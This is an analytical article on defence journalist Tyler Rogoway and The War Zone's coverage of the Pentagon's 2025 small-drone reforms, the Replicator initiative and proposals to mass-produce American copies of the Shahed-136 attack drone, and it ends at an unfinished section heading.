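# Tyler Rogoway and The War Zone on the Pentagon's 2025 drive for drone dominance

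## Tyler Rogoway, The War Zone and the Army's 2025 turn to small drones

Tyler Rogoway is an American defence journalist and the editor-in-chief of The War Zone (TWZ), a news site about military technology and strategy. In 2025 the site followed the Pentagon's push to give American forces large numbers of cheap drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first ordered the Army to reorganise, under what became the Army Transformation Initiative, and then extended the push to all the services in a July memorandum. By then Rogoway had spent years accusing the Pentagon of ignoring such weapons.

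Rogoway first ran Foxtrot Alpha, a defence section he created at Jalopnik, Gawker Media's car site. Adweek reported that he then moved to The Drive, a Time Inc. car site, to cover defence and aviation. The War Zone developed within The Drive.

Much of what the site publishes is staff reporting. TWZ's *The Team* lists Joseph Trevithick, the deputy editor, who joined in early 2017; Howard Altman, a senior staff writer and former senior managing editor of Military Times; and Thomas Newdick, a staff writer since 2020 and former editor of AirForces Monthly. Their signed articles rely on documents and on interviews with officials and manufacturers. Rogoway's essays are long, written in the first person, and openly argue for a policy. Newdick wrote the site's report on the Army's reorganisation, so it would be a mistake to read it as Rogoway's voice.

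### Neglect at both ends of the range

In 2016 Rogoway criticised the Air Force in TWZ's *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*, an exposé on the unmanned combat air vehicle, or UCAV. This was a stealthy, pilotless jet about the size of a fighter that could bomb fixed targets deep inside defended airspace and coordinate with other UCAVs. Boeing and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had flown two small demonstrators, the X-45As, from 2002. On the programme's 50th test flight, a simulated enemy radar came on without warning. The two aircraft assessed their positions, weapons and fuel, then one turned to attack and requested permission from the ground operator, who gave it. They then dealt with a second target that was harder to detect.

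In 2006 the Air Force left the joint programme that had absorbed the X-45 and started no public combat drone project of its own. The Navy continued with a larger aircraft, the X-47B, which landed on a carrier in 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015. The Navy then chose a tanker drone instead of a bomber.

Rogoway offered two explanations for the Air Force's exit and did not choose between them. The Air Force may have buried the UCAV because it threatened both a service run by fighter pilots and the F-35 fighter programme, or it may already have had something similar in secret. As evidence of a secret aircraft, he cited the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that observers spotted at Kandahar in 2007, and the retirement of the F-117 stealth bomber in 2008 with no obvious successor. This evidence is circumstantial, and he acknowledged that the RQ-170 carried only sensors as far as anyone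 knew.

His case for the aircraft itself is stronger. The F-35A has a combat radius of about 590 miles, so its bases or tankers have to be within reach of Chinese missiles. UCAVs were generally expected to have two to four times the radius of crewed fighters. With no pilots to train, the aircraft could stay in storage until a war, and designers could build them for perhaps 2,000 flying hours instead of 8,000. His case on price is weaker. Rogoway repeated an estimate that four or even six UCAVs would cost as much as one stealthy fighter, but nobody had built a production model that could confirm it.

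Rogoway's standard example for cheap drones is the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, when Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from modified hobby drones onto Iraqi troops and their allies. In TWZ's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, an essay mostly about drones that pick their own targets, he wrote that the Pentagon "largely sat on this problem for years" until those attacks came. He blamed a lack of imagination and a habit of measuring threats by their most expensive weapons, though he granted that the US had since made major strides in defending itself.

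He connected the two complaints in September 2025, in TWZ's *U.S. Needs To Be Building Tens Of Thousands Of Shahed-136 Clones*. He saw the "same exact flavor of apathy" towards cheap long-range drones as towards the UCAV a decade earlier, and thought the failure on cheap drones was arguably worse.

Mosul supports this argument less strongly than Rogoway suggests. It showed that American and allied troops needed protection from cheap drones, but not that the US Army, which could call on jets and attack helicopters, needed thousands of its own. The argument for that came from the war in Ukraine.

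### The drones in question

The Pentagon sorts uncrewed aircraft into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Group 1 covers drones of up to 20 pounds, and Group 2 covers those from 21 to 55 pounds. These two groups are the small drones of the 2025 policy. Group 3 goes up to 1,320 pounds and includes the Shahed-136, the Iranian long-range attack drone that Russia also builds. Anything heavier is in Group 4 if it normally flies below 18,000 feet, like the Army's Gray Eagle, or Group 5 if it normally flies above that, like the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper.

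Two other terms apply to drones in more than one group. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that its operator flies using live video from its camera, often with an explosive on board. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. Most armed FPV drones are one-way attack drones, and so is the Shahed-136, though it flies to fixed coordinates without anyone steering it.

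How each is controlled determines what it can do. Rogoway explained in his TWZ essay on autonomy that an FPV operator can chase a moving vehicle but usually has to stay within about a dozen miles of the drone, with a clear line of sight. Hills and buildings block the signal, jammers can break it, and the transmissions can reveal the operator's location.

In Ukraine, small drones grew from a nuisance into one of the main weapons of the war. The Ukrainian defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. That month Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times that drones were inflicting about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. His figure was an estimate rather than a count, and Ukraine relied on drones partly because it was short of artillery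 shells. Even so, the numbers were too large for any army planning for a land war to ignore.

### Hegseth's order to the Army

Hegseth sent his memo on Army reform to senior Pentagon leaders on 30 April 2025. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* lists its stated priorities as defending the homeland and deterring China in the Indo-Pacific. Under the memo, every division, the Army's main fighting formation of 10,000 or more soldiers, was to have drones and "launched effects" by the end of 2026, according to Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025). Launched effects are small drones that soldiers launch from a vehicle or aircraft to scout, jam or strike. Hegseth also wanted every manoeuvre platoon to have some defence against drones by 2026.

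The requirement had a deadline but no quantity. Task & Purpose described it as drones "in some capacity", which a division could meet with a handful. The figure of about 1,000 per division comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the plan. Across ten active divisions, that is about 10,000 drones, fewer than Ukraine planned to buy every day in 2025. The comparison gives an idea of how much smaller the plan was than the drone effort in the war that inspired it, though it is a little unfair because the US Army was not at war in Europe and many of its drones are reusable scouts.

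Hegseth also told the Army to cut back its crewed attack helicopter units and add "inexpensive drone swarms capable of overwhelming adversaries."

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and the chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, turned the order into a programme the next day. In *Letter to the Force*, Driscoll and George (2025) argued that autonomous systems were becoming deadlier and cheaper, and that new commercial technology was advancing faster than the Army's ways of countering it. Much of their programme had little to do with drones. It merged two large commands, cut 1,000 headquarters staff posts, and converted all infantry brigades into lighter "mobile" ones. It also removed one air cavalry squadron, a helicopter scouting unit, from each active combat aviation brigade.

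The money was to come from equipment the Army no longer wanted:

- The AH-64D Apache, an attack helicopter that the Army first fielded in 1997. Driscoll and George called it outdated. The newer AH-64E, with more powerful engines and better data links, would stay.
- The MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a large drone that watches and strikes from medium altitude for long periods. Driscoll and George called it obsolete. Defense News' *Army aviation charts new course as it grapples with surprise cuts* (2025) specified that purchases would end for the active force.
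- The Humvee and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), the better-armoured truck that the Army had been buying to replace many Humvees. Driscoll and George counted both as excess.
- The M10 Booker, a new light tank for infantry brigades. The letter leaves it out, but an Army official confirmed its end to Breaking Defense. Driscoll told reporters that the Army had wanted a small tank it could drop into difficult places and "got a heavy tank."

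George's general reason, given in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders propose bolstering lethality through transformation*, was that technology was changing too fast for the Army to tie its money to particular programmes, so it had to "buy capabilities" instead.

Newdick's report for the site, *Stop Buying MQ-1C Gray Eagle Drones Army's Top Leadership Decrees*, appeared the day after the letter and examined one of these judgements. C. Mark Brinkley, a spokesman for the Gray Eagle's maker, General Atomics, told him that soldiers who had used the aircraft in combat wanted more of them, and that "backpack drones" could not replace it. The company added that a Gray Eagle had found targets during an Army exercise in March while flying high and far enough away to stay out of danger. Newdick contrasted this with the growing number of MQ-9 Reapers, a larger related drone, that Houthi forces had shot down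 over Yemen.

General Atomics sells the Gray Eagle, and an exercise does not show how the aircraft would fare over Yemen. But Brinkley was right that a quadcopter cannot carry long-range sensors for hours, so dropping the Gray Eagle gives up a kind of reconnaissance that small drones do not supply. The Army's letter does not address this loss. Newdick did not say whether the Army was right, but he noted that the cuts were only a recommendation and would probably meet resistance.

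Rogoway did not sign that report. In his September 2025 TWZ essay, he welcomes "some much-needed change" in the Pentagon's use of short-range drones, but he never names the Army's programme, so the essay cannot count as an endorsement of it.

Defense One (2026) found that many items in the initiative were months or years older than Hegseth's memo. Maj. Gen. Clair Gill, who ran the Army's aviation school, told Defense News that all the initiative did was "accelerate". In late 2023 the Army had decided to trim its Black Hawk fleet by 8 per cent. A few months later it cancelled a new scout helicopter, and it was already looking for ways to retire the AH-64D. The firm date for drones in every division looks like Hegseth's more distinctive contribution.

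### What the Army had done by late 2026

The M10 Booker was the first program to be cut. On 11 June 2025 the U.S. Army announced in *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025) that it had terminated early production and would not start full production. The decision came within weeks of the tank completing its tests. *M10 Booker*, by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), records that the Army finished live-fire trials in March and operational trials in April.

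The helicopter cuts also moved quickly. Col. Tim Jaeger, the Army's director of aviation, said in Breaking Defense's *Army making 'significant headway' in ATI aviation overhaul* (2026) that by April 2026 the Army had shed nearly 60 per cent of its AH-64Ds and transferred 1,100 aircraft between units in a year. It had deactivated seven of the 11 active air cavalry squadrons that Breaking Defense (2025) had listed for closure. Task & Purpose reported in September 2025 that the Army would also cut 6,500 aviation jobs.

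The fiscal 2027 budget request then went well beyond retiring an old model. By Fox News's figures, it cut Apache purchases from about $362 million to $1.5 million and Black Hawk purchases from about $913 million to $39 million. At a House hearing on 12 May 2026, Rep. Rosa DeLauro, whose district includes the Black Hawk factory, told Hegseth that the request would in effect shut down every current Army aircraft line. He replied that the aviation plan was "something we're taking another look at", according to AviationPros' *Hegseth Rethinking Army Reforms, Cuts to Aviation*.

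A week later, Gen. Christopher LaNeve confirmed that the Army was reviewing its whole aviation plan, according to Defense Daily's *Army Relooking At Its 'Whole Aviation Transformation' Plan, Acting Chief Tells Lawmakers*. LaNeve was acting chief of staff because Hegseth had removed George earlier that spring, the Washington Examiner reported. Driscoll also softened his position on the Humvee, telling senators that it would still be used on the border and in natural disasters. None of the three announced that the Army would resume a purchase it had cancelled.

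There was also a practical argument for keeping attack helicopters. A listing in TWZ's *Army Aviation Association of America 2026* credits AH-64E Apaches with 13 drone kills in 14 engagements during Operation Flyswatter. If results like that hold up in combat, crewed helicopters become one of the defences against drones, which were supposed to displace them.

The Army had more trouble with its drone units than with its helicopter cuts. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was closing the Unmanned Assault Battalion, a 600-member unit in Europe that it had set up less than a year earlier to apply lessons from Ukraine. Sampson (2026) reported in *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit* that lawmakers of both parties demanded an explanation. Army leaders answered that the battalion had always been temporary and that drones belonged at every level, down to the squad. This fits Hegseth's order,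 which called for drones in every division rather than a specialist corps, but it also means dissolving a unit dedicated to learning how to use them.

*LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in October LaNeve renamed the command that plans the future force, calling it Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, and assured manufacturers that the Army was not abandoning modernisation. Hegseth's deadline for the divisions is 31 December 2026. *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones to every squad* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in September Army leaders were still describing the spread of drones through the force as work in progress.

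## The July 2025 memo and The War Zone's report on it

Ten weeks after telling the Army to put drones in every division, Hegseth extended the push to all the services and rewrote the rules for buying small drones. He released the July memo on 10 July 2025 with a video in which a small drone brings him the document outside the Pentagon. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) has a one-page covering letter and a six-page attachment that contains nearly all the rules.

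The memo builds on an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 6 June. Most of the order, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (Federal Register, 2025), concerns commercial drone flights, air taxis and exports. One section directs the Pentagon to favour American-made drones and to expand its Blue List within 90 days. The list contains drones, parts and software that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, has vetted for military use. Listed products must comply with a law against buying drones or key parts from certain foreign suppliers, mainly Chinese ones.

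Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to build up American manufacturing by approving "hundreds of American products" for the military to buy, arm combat units with a variety of cheap drones, and train with them realistically in "force-on-force drone wars" from 2026. He blamed the drone shortage on bureaucracy, saying that while world production soared, "the previous administration deployed red tape."

The complaint about red tape had some basis, although the covering letter gives no examples. The attachment cancels two policies. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to 'unleash' use of small drones in new memo* (2025), one governed how the services applied the ban on foreign drones, and the other limited when units could buy small drones with a government purchase card. A military official told the site that the two were "overly restrictive and burdensome" and sometimes went further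 than the law. The Biden administration had left them in place even after Congress allowed more exceptions in 2023.

### Ammunition instead of aircraft

The services had accounted for small drones as durable property, and a soldier who lost one could face an investigation. Breaking Defense reported in October 2024 that some soldiers hesitated to switch their drones on, because a dead battery or a gust of wind might lead to an investigation. The memo classifies drones in Groups 1 and 2 as "consumable commodities", like grenades. This is probably the most useful of the changes, because it needs no new money and removes a reason not to practise.

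Colonels and Navy captains may now buy, test and train with small drones. The permission covers laboratory prototypes, commercial products and drones that troops make themselves, as long as these comply with the law and stay off the Pentagon's networks. The officers cannot delegate this authority. Large purchases need the approval of the first general, admiral or equivalent civilian above them.

Hegseth also removed many of the checks that apply to aircraft. The services must exempt small drones from airworthiness rules "with few exceptions", and the drones no longer have to meet a NATO standard for common control systems. Boards that rule on arming a drone have 30 days to respond, and battery certification should take a week.

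Caitlin Lee of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, defended this approach in Task & Purpose's *How far does the US military have to go to catch up*, arguing that a drone with nobody on board does not need "triple redundancy" in its software or hardware. But Crispin Burke, a retired Black Hawk pilot who later helped train drone units, warned in Small Wars Journal's *Small Drones, Big Limits* (2025) that squads launching cheap drones on demand could hit friendly aircraft, and that a single collision might force the Army to rethink the idea.

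The rules on autonomy are tighter. Colonels may test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the tests take place in a controlled environment, in coordination with the base commander. This permission does not cover drones that pick and attack targets by themselves.

### The deadlines

The attachment sets these main dates:

- **1 September 2025:** the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force set up active-duty experimental units to help spread small drones quickly.
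- **Within 60 days (8 September 2025):** the service secretaries identify programmes that drones could replace at lower cost or with more lethal effect.
- **Within 90 days (8 October 2025):** the services choose at least three national ranges for drone training, at least one of them with areas over water.
- **End of 2026:** every squad has "low-cost, expendable drones", with combat units in the Indo-Pacific first.
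- **By 2027:** major training events include drones.
- **End of 2027:** the US has "domain dominance" in small drones.

Hegseth did not define dominance, and he again did not specify a number of drones. An infantry squad, roughly ten soldiers, could arguably meet its deadline with a couple of drones.

Reports differ on when that deadline falls. Breaking Defense gave it as the end of fiscal 2026 (30 September) and applied it only to Army squads. The attachment reads "By the end of 2026, every squad", and because it marks fiscal years with "FY" elsewhere, 2026 here should mean the calendar year. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth directive on 'unleashing U.S. military drone dominance' includes deadlines* (2025) and Task & Purpose both give the end of 2026.

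A second version of the memo, which the Department of Defense marked "Corrected Copy", does not change this. It contains only the covering letter, which does not mention squads, and according to its footnote, the correction added an "UNCLASSIFIED" marking. The deadline is therefore 31 December 2026, and the wording does not limit it to the Army.

### Trevithick's same-day article

Joseph Trevithick covered the memo on the day of its release in TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* (2025). Like Newdick's report on the Army, this was a staff article, but Trevithick gave his own opinion more freely, calling the policies "a huge shift that could not come soon enough". He explained that accounting for drones as ammunition would let the services issue them to very small units and would also change how the services maintained and supplied them.

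He also saw signs that attitudes had begun to change before the memo. The Army had just asked industry about producing up to 10,000 cheap small drones within a year. Lt. Gen. Benjamin Watson, the head of Marine Corps training, had said in April that a Marine with a precision weapon could kill at up to 500 metres, and that drones could extend that range to 15 or 20 kilometres and beyond.

Trevithick's account of the rules is close to the text, with two exceptions. He took the colonels' power to grant "authority to operate" to mean that they decide who may fly. The attachment applies the same phrase to products on the Blue List, which suggests it means approval of the equipment. He also wrote that officials would explore treating Group 3 drones as consumables. Hegseth's request was vaguer: he asked for a review of the drone categories and of the wide range of weights in Group 3. The consumables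 rule applies only to drones up to 55 pounds, so it does not cover anything like the Shahed-136.

He had doubts about whether the Pentagon could carry out the plan. It had launched several earlier initiatives with much the same aims, but American forces still lagged. Chinese firms were major suppliers of small drones and their parts, which was a problem for any plan to use up drones like ammunition. Short-range drones were also less likely to matter "at a grand scale" across the distances of the Pacific.

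The supply problem was real. Six days after the memo, Hegseth toured a display of 18 American prototypes at the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said they had taken an average of 18 months to develop, compared with up to six years normally, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon to Increase Low-Cost Drone Production in U.S* (2025). That is evidence of fast design, but not of the ability to make motors and batteries in bulk without Chinese suppliers.

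The officials in charge, West and Metz (2026), acknowledged the difficulty in February 2026, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* that rising demand might strain American component makers. They expected that they would not bar motors and batteries from "covered countries", the legal term for the restricted suppliers' home countries, until the second round of their buying programme.

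Trevithick acknowledged that small drones would still have uses in the Pacific, and that not every weapon had to suit that theatre. Lee made a more specific case to Task & Purpose, saying that small drones could help American allies "blunt an invasion" and give more advanced US weapons time to arrive. This is a real but narrow use, for troops already within a few miles of the landing. The memo gives no reason why Indo-Pacific units should get the drones first.

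### What became of Replicator

Trevithick's main example of an earlier effort was Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 as a way to offset China's advantage in numbers. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose within 18 to 24 months. It was to cost about $1 billion over two years. The systems the Pentagon chose included the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that can circle before it strikes, and an uncrewed submarine. The deadline was August 2025, a few months earlier than the date Trevithick gave.

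T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase at DIU, left in the early summer of 2025. He said that August that "hundreds of drones" had reached troops by the time he left and thousands more were on contract. Aviation Today (2025) quoted him as calling this "a win, and sort of, mission accomplished," a generous verdict given the goal of thousands in the field.

The Pentagon did not offer a better number. When the deadline passed, a defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) described steps to ensure a "successful transition" of the drones to the services, but declined to add anything on cost or progress. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also puts the total at hundreds, citing one former official who is probably Allen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number was classified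 but seemed to be in the hundreds. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined whether the first systems suited commanders in the Pacific, but it is classified and has no redacted version.

So the public figure depends heavily on one man's recollection of progress about two months before the deadline. In *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, cannot say whether industry delivered enough by August 2025, but think it may have done so since. Hicks has an obvious stake in the answer. They also quote Adm. Samuel Paparo, the commander in the Indo-Pacific, who said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive".

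On the available evidence, Replicator missed its deadline by a wide margin, and Trevithick was right to be wary of another one. A late delivery would still have some value.

Hicks and Sherman give two reasons for the trouble that also bear on Hegseth's diagnosis, and letting colonels sign for purchases fixes neither. They say Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and then passed no new one the following year. They also say American industry had not matured, partly because the Chinese company DJI had all but cornered the market in small drones.

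### The critics and the Pentagon's answer

The aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia (2025) also raised the issue of money in *July 2025 Letter*, asking where the funds were in the defence budget. The memo gives no figure. Hegseth told the services to budget for testing and training, and gave two offices 30 days to propose loans, advance purchases or other incentives for manufacturers.

Aboulafia thought the hard part was working out how to use drones and training people to do it, and he complained that the guidance hardly mentioned either. His complaint is unfair about training, which takes up a good part of the attachment, but fairer about tactics. The memo doesn't address a question he passed on from another analyst, Byron Callan, about what a squad would leave behind if it had to carry a couple of FPV drones.

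His other main worry, which he credited to the journalist Vago Muradian, was that officers buying for themselves would produce a "mish-mash of systems". Burke made the same point in more detail in Small Wars Journal. The Army could end up with dozens of models, each with its own parts and controls, and someone trained on one might be unable to fly another. Dropping the NATO control standard makes this more likely. Hegseth did want some variety at first. He wanted to buy small lots every few months so that no single maker could lock the Pentagon in, and to use troops' ratings on the Blue List to guide the larger orders.

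Burke also doubted how far Ukraine's experience would transfer. Neither side there controls the air, so drones do work that American forces would usually leave to crewed aircraft. He cited Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months flying FPV drones for Ukraine. Jajcay estimated that nearly 20 per cent of them failed to take off because of technical faults, and that Russian jamming defeated nearly 30 per cent of sorties. These are one volunteer's estimates, and both sides have since started using fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. They still show that drones built to be "low-cost" and "expendable" are less reliable. Burke wanted the Army to put defence against drones ahead of buying its own.

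The Pentagon gave its fullest answer on money in the February 2026 testimony. Owen West, whom the July memo lists as its point of contact, and Travis Metz, who manages the Drone Dominance Program, told senators they had $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Military operators would judge the drones in open competitions, and each round would have fewer winners and bigger orders. The testimony answers Aboulafia's question about funds, seven months later. The plan it describes also helps limit the mish-mash, at least for drones bought through that programme.

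Hegseth went further on 29 June 2026 by putting one office over nearly all drone programmes. Under *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's additional name since September 2025), the office sets and enforces joint technical standards and can halt the fielding of any system. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reported that the largest programmes stay with the services and that the effect on drone projects already under way was unclear.

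In the new memo, Hegseth did not cancel the colonels' buying powers, but he in effect conceded that someone has to make the equipment work together. He also reused his 2025 sentence about soaring world production, replacing the part about the previous administration's red tape with "the United States has been slow to field these capabilities at scale."

Independent testing had meanwhile shrunk. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30, and Military Times cited a Government Accountability Office finding that the office was watching only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. Not all of those programmes involve drones, but fewer outside testers make it harder to know whether equipment bought in a hurry works.

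In his September 2025 essay for TWZ, Rogoway welcomed the change on short-range drones but complained, much like Trevithick with his "long overdue", that the Pentagon had been "bizarrely slow" to adopt cheap drones for attack. He called this "glaring" for short-range types after Ukraine. The passage does not name the memo either.

Klare's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (2025) described the memo as the "low" end of a two-part strategy, with pilotless fighters at an estimated $25 million to $30 million each near the high end. Rogoway had complained that both ends were neglected. Long-range one-way attack drones fall between the two, and he found the lack of urgency about them "even more frustrating".

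## Rogoway's call for tens of thousands of long-range attack drones

Rogoway wanted the Pentagon to copy the Shahed-136, a drone Russia fires at Ukraine every day. It is about 11 feet long and eight feet wide, with a small piston engine and a warhead of 50 to 100 pounds. It flies roughly 1,000 miles at the speed of a light aircraft. In his September 2025 essay for TWZ, Rogoway wrote that Russia was making thousands of them a month and might build more than 50,000 in 2026. He wanted the US to produce "tens of thousands of these weapons a year, not hundreds or a few thousand."

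Iran had loosely copied an Israeli design, and Rogoway thought another copy would serve the US well because the hard design work was already done and small companies could do the rest.

### Two designs and a deep stockpile

Rogoway asked for two standard designs. One would be a close copy of the Shahed with a range of about 1,000 miles, and would make up most of the force in both Europe and Asia. Troops could launch it from a shipping container, a catapult or a truck, so an enemy would struggle to find the launchers. The other would be larger, more expensive and fewer in number, with a range of more than 2,000 miles, enough to reach mainland China from Guam. He wanted it in case resupplying anything closer became too dangerous in the first days of a war.

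Rogoway proposed only two designs because a wide assortment would be harder to build, store and maintain in such quantities, while two could share launchers, training and planning software. The government would own the rights to both, so it could invite separate bids for the airframe, engine, flight controls and assembly without depending on one contractor. Many firms would build the same aircraft, which would lower the price and keep production going if one factory failed. Others would supply sensors, jammers and warheads to fit it.

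The Pentagon was already looking for cheaper missiles that industry could build quickly on demand. Rogoway doubted that this would work in a war with China. He expected cyberattacks and sabotage to hit American factories, power and transport, and global supply chains to break, just when the Pentagon needed more weapons. American industry also lagged in making cheap composite airframes, simple flight controls and small engines. So he wanted the drones built in peacetime and distributed widely. Once the stockpile reached tens of thousands, production could slow, and exports could help keep the factories open.

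That last step is a weak point. Factories making tens of thousands of drones a year would fill such a stockpile within a few years, and a company has little reason to invest in a production line that will soon slow down. Rogoway did not estimate how many drones allies might buy.

Stored drones also go out of date. According to a paper from RUSI, a British defence research institute, drones become less effective as the enemy adapts, and they need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. The paper describes the airframe as the "least important component". Rogoway's plan partly allows for this, since he wanted to stockpile basic airframes and add newer payloads later. But he also wanted thousands of drones packed in containers across the Pacific, ready to fire, and those would need constant updates.

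### What a Tomahawk would buy

Rogoway put the price of a Shahed at about $50,000, though he noted that some estimates were far lower. He wrote that a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, has the same range and costs 30 to 40 times as much. That makes $1.5 million to $2 million per missile.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, said in an interview with Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the cost of 400 Tomahawks would buy 46,000 LUCAS drones, or 115 drones per missile. The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed.

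Horowitz did not say which prices he used. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, puts LUCAS at about $35,000, according to Altman (2026), in *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. At that price, his ratio implies a Tomahawk costing about $4 million. DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* gives a looser figure for the drone, $55,000 or less. The ratio changes a good deal with the choice of prices:

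| Price of one drone | Price of one Tomahawk | Drones per Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (Rogoway, for a Shahed) | $1.5–2 million (Rogoway) | 30–40 |
| $35,000 (CENTCOM, for LUCAS) | $1.5–2 million (Rogoway) | 43–57 |
| $55,000 (DefenseScoop's upper figure) | $4 million (implied by Horowitz) | 73 |
| $35,000 (CENTCOM, for LUCAS) | $4 million (implied by Horowitz) | 115 |

The two men's figures therefore differ mostly because they use different prices for the missile. That price depends on the size of the order and on which costs the buyer counts, so both figures may be defensible. Still, 115 is at the end of the range that favours the drone.

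The warheads make a bigger difference. A Tomahawk's is in the 1,000-pound class. The Aviationist (2026) gives LUCAS a payload of 40 pounds, so it would take 25 drones to carry the same weight. That cuts the drone's advantage on Horowitz's figures from 115 to one to less than five to one. On Rogoway's prices, with the Shahed's larger warhead, it is between 1.5 and four to one.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* in March 2026 that defenders in Ukraine could often stop up to 80 per cent of a barrage. At that rate, 23 of the 115 drones would arrive, carrying a total of 920 pounds, slightly less than the one Tomahawk carries. This comparison favours the Tomahawk, because it uses the highest loss rate in that range for the drones and assumes that the Tomahawk always gets through.

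Total explosive weight is a crude measure. Twenty-three small warheads could wreck parked aircraft or radars in 23 places, which one Tomahawk could not do, but they would be a poor substitute against a large reinforced building. Rogoway, who called the Tomahawk far more capable, wanted both weapons, and Horowitz likewise wanted a "high-low mix". Judged by price alone, the drones look like a much better bargain for destroying targets than they probably are. Rogoway's case is stronger on what the enemy has to spend to stop them.

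### Using up the enemy's interceptors

Rogoway thought the drone's vulnerability was "actually a positive" because shooting it down uses up the enemy's interceptors, the missiles and other weapons that defenders fire at incoming aircraft, missiles and drones. The best interceptors cost millions of dollars and take a long time to replace. Rogoway argued that defenders who see a drone coming have to shoot, because they cannot tell whether it has a warhead or where it is going. If they use a scarce missile to destroy a $50,000 drone, the attacker may benefit from the exchange, since the enemy has one fewer interceptor to fire at American aircraft and better missiles.

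He made an exception for very short-range defences. Guns, guided rockets, lasers and microwave weapons can destroy drones without using up large missiles, but they protect only a few miles at best. An enemy could put them around only its most valuable sites and would have to let the drones come dangerously close.

Five months after the essay, the war with Iran showed how cheap drones can strain expensive air defenses, in this case those of the US and its partners. Horowitz and Kahn put the cost of an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, against $35,000 for the drone it destroys, a ratio of more than 100 to one. By 2 March 2026, days into the war, the United Arab Emirates had reported 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles aimed at it. Lockheed Martin had made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. American media were reporting possible shortages within two days.

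This supports Rogoway's reasoning, although the ballistic missiles used up interceptors too. It also shows that a defender can limit the damage with cheaper interceptors. The American Coyote costs $125,000 a shot, which brings the cost ratio below four to one, and Ukraine, which has years of practice against Shaheds, offered to supply its own drone interceptors. Cheap drones do the most harm to a defender that has stocked mainly expensive missiles, and China has had plenty of time to learn from the war in Ukraine. Rogoway accepted that China could replace its interceptors faster than the US could, but he expected a violent war to use them up faster than any country could make them.

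In his interview with Altman, Horowitz complained that LUCAS drones are "just pretty easy to shoot down." He still wanted the US to have tens or even hundreds of thousands of such weapons. He suggested firing them in large volumes to overwhelm defences, or alongside better weapons to distract the defenders. Rogoway had proposed much the same, so the complaint is less of an objection to his proposal than it sounds. It matters more for small numbers of drones, because a few dozen can neither overwhelm a serious air defence nor use up much of its ammunition.

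### Whether they would matter against China

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, made a broader objection in *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, December 2025). He argued that the lessons of Ukraine do not apply to a conflict with China, and that high-end forces would decide such a conflict.

Rogoway's two designs would have the range for the Pacific that small drones lack, but their low speed is a harder problem. The Shahed's top speed is about 100 knots, so a drone like it would need nearly nine hours to fly 1,000 miles and more than 17 to fly 2,000. Unlike an airfield or a port, a warship could move hundreds of miles in that time, and the ships of an invasion fleet would be among the most important targets in a war over Taiwan. Rogoway thought better sensors and AI would eventually let the drones find moving targets, but the basic version he wanted immediately could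 not.

He would also have replied that he was not asking the US to give up its high-end forces. The drones were meant to help those forces survive by drawing fire and forcing the enemy to spread out its defences. He expected even a limited war with China to involve tens of thousands of targets, too many to hit with expensive missiles alone.

The disagreement is then largely about money. At $50,000 each, 20,000 drones would cost $1 billion, the price of 500 to 670 Tomahawks by Rogoway's figures. Bronk's objection would be strong if that money came out of missile purchases, but Rogoway did not say where it should come from. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the US spent less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on cheap precision weapons, which suggests that it could buy many more without deep cuts elsewhere. Bronk's thesis is a good reason not to build a Pacific strategy around Shahed copies,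 but a weaker reason not to have a large supply of them.

### LUCAS came first

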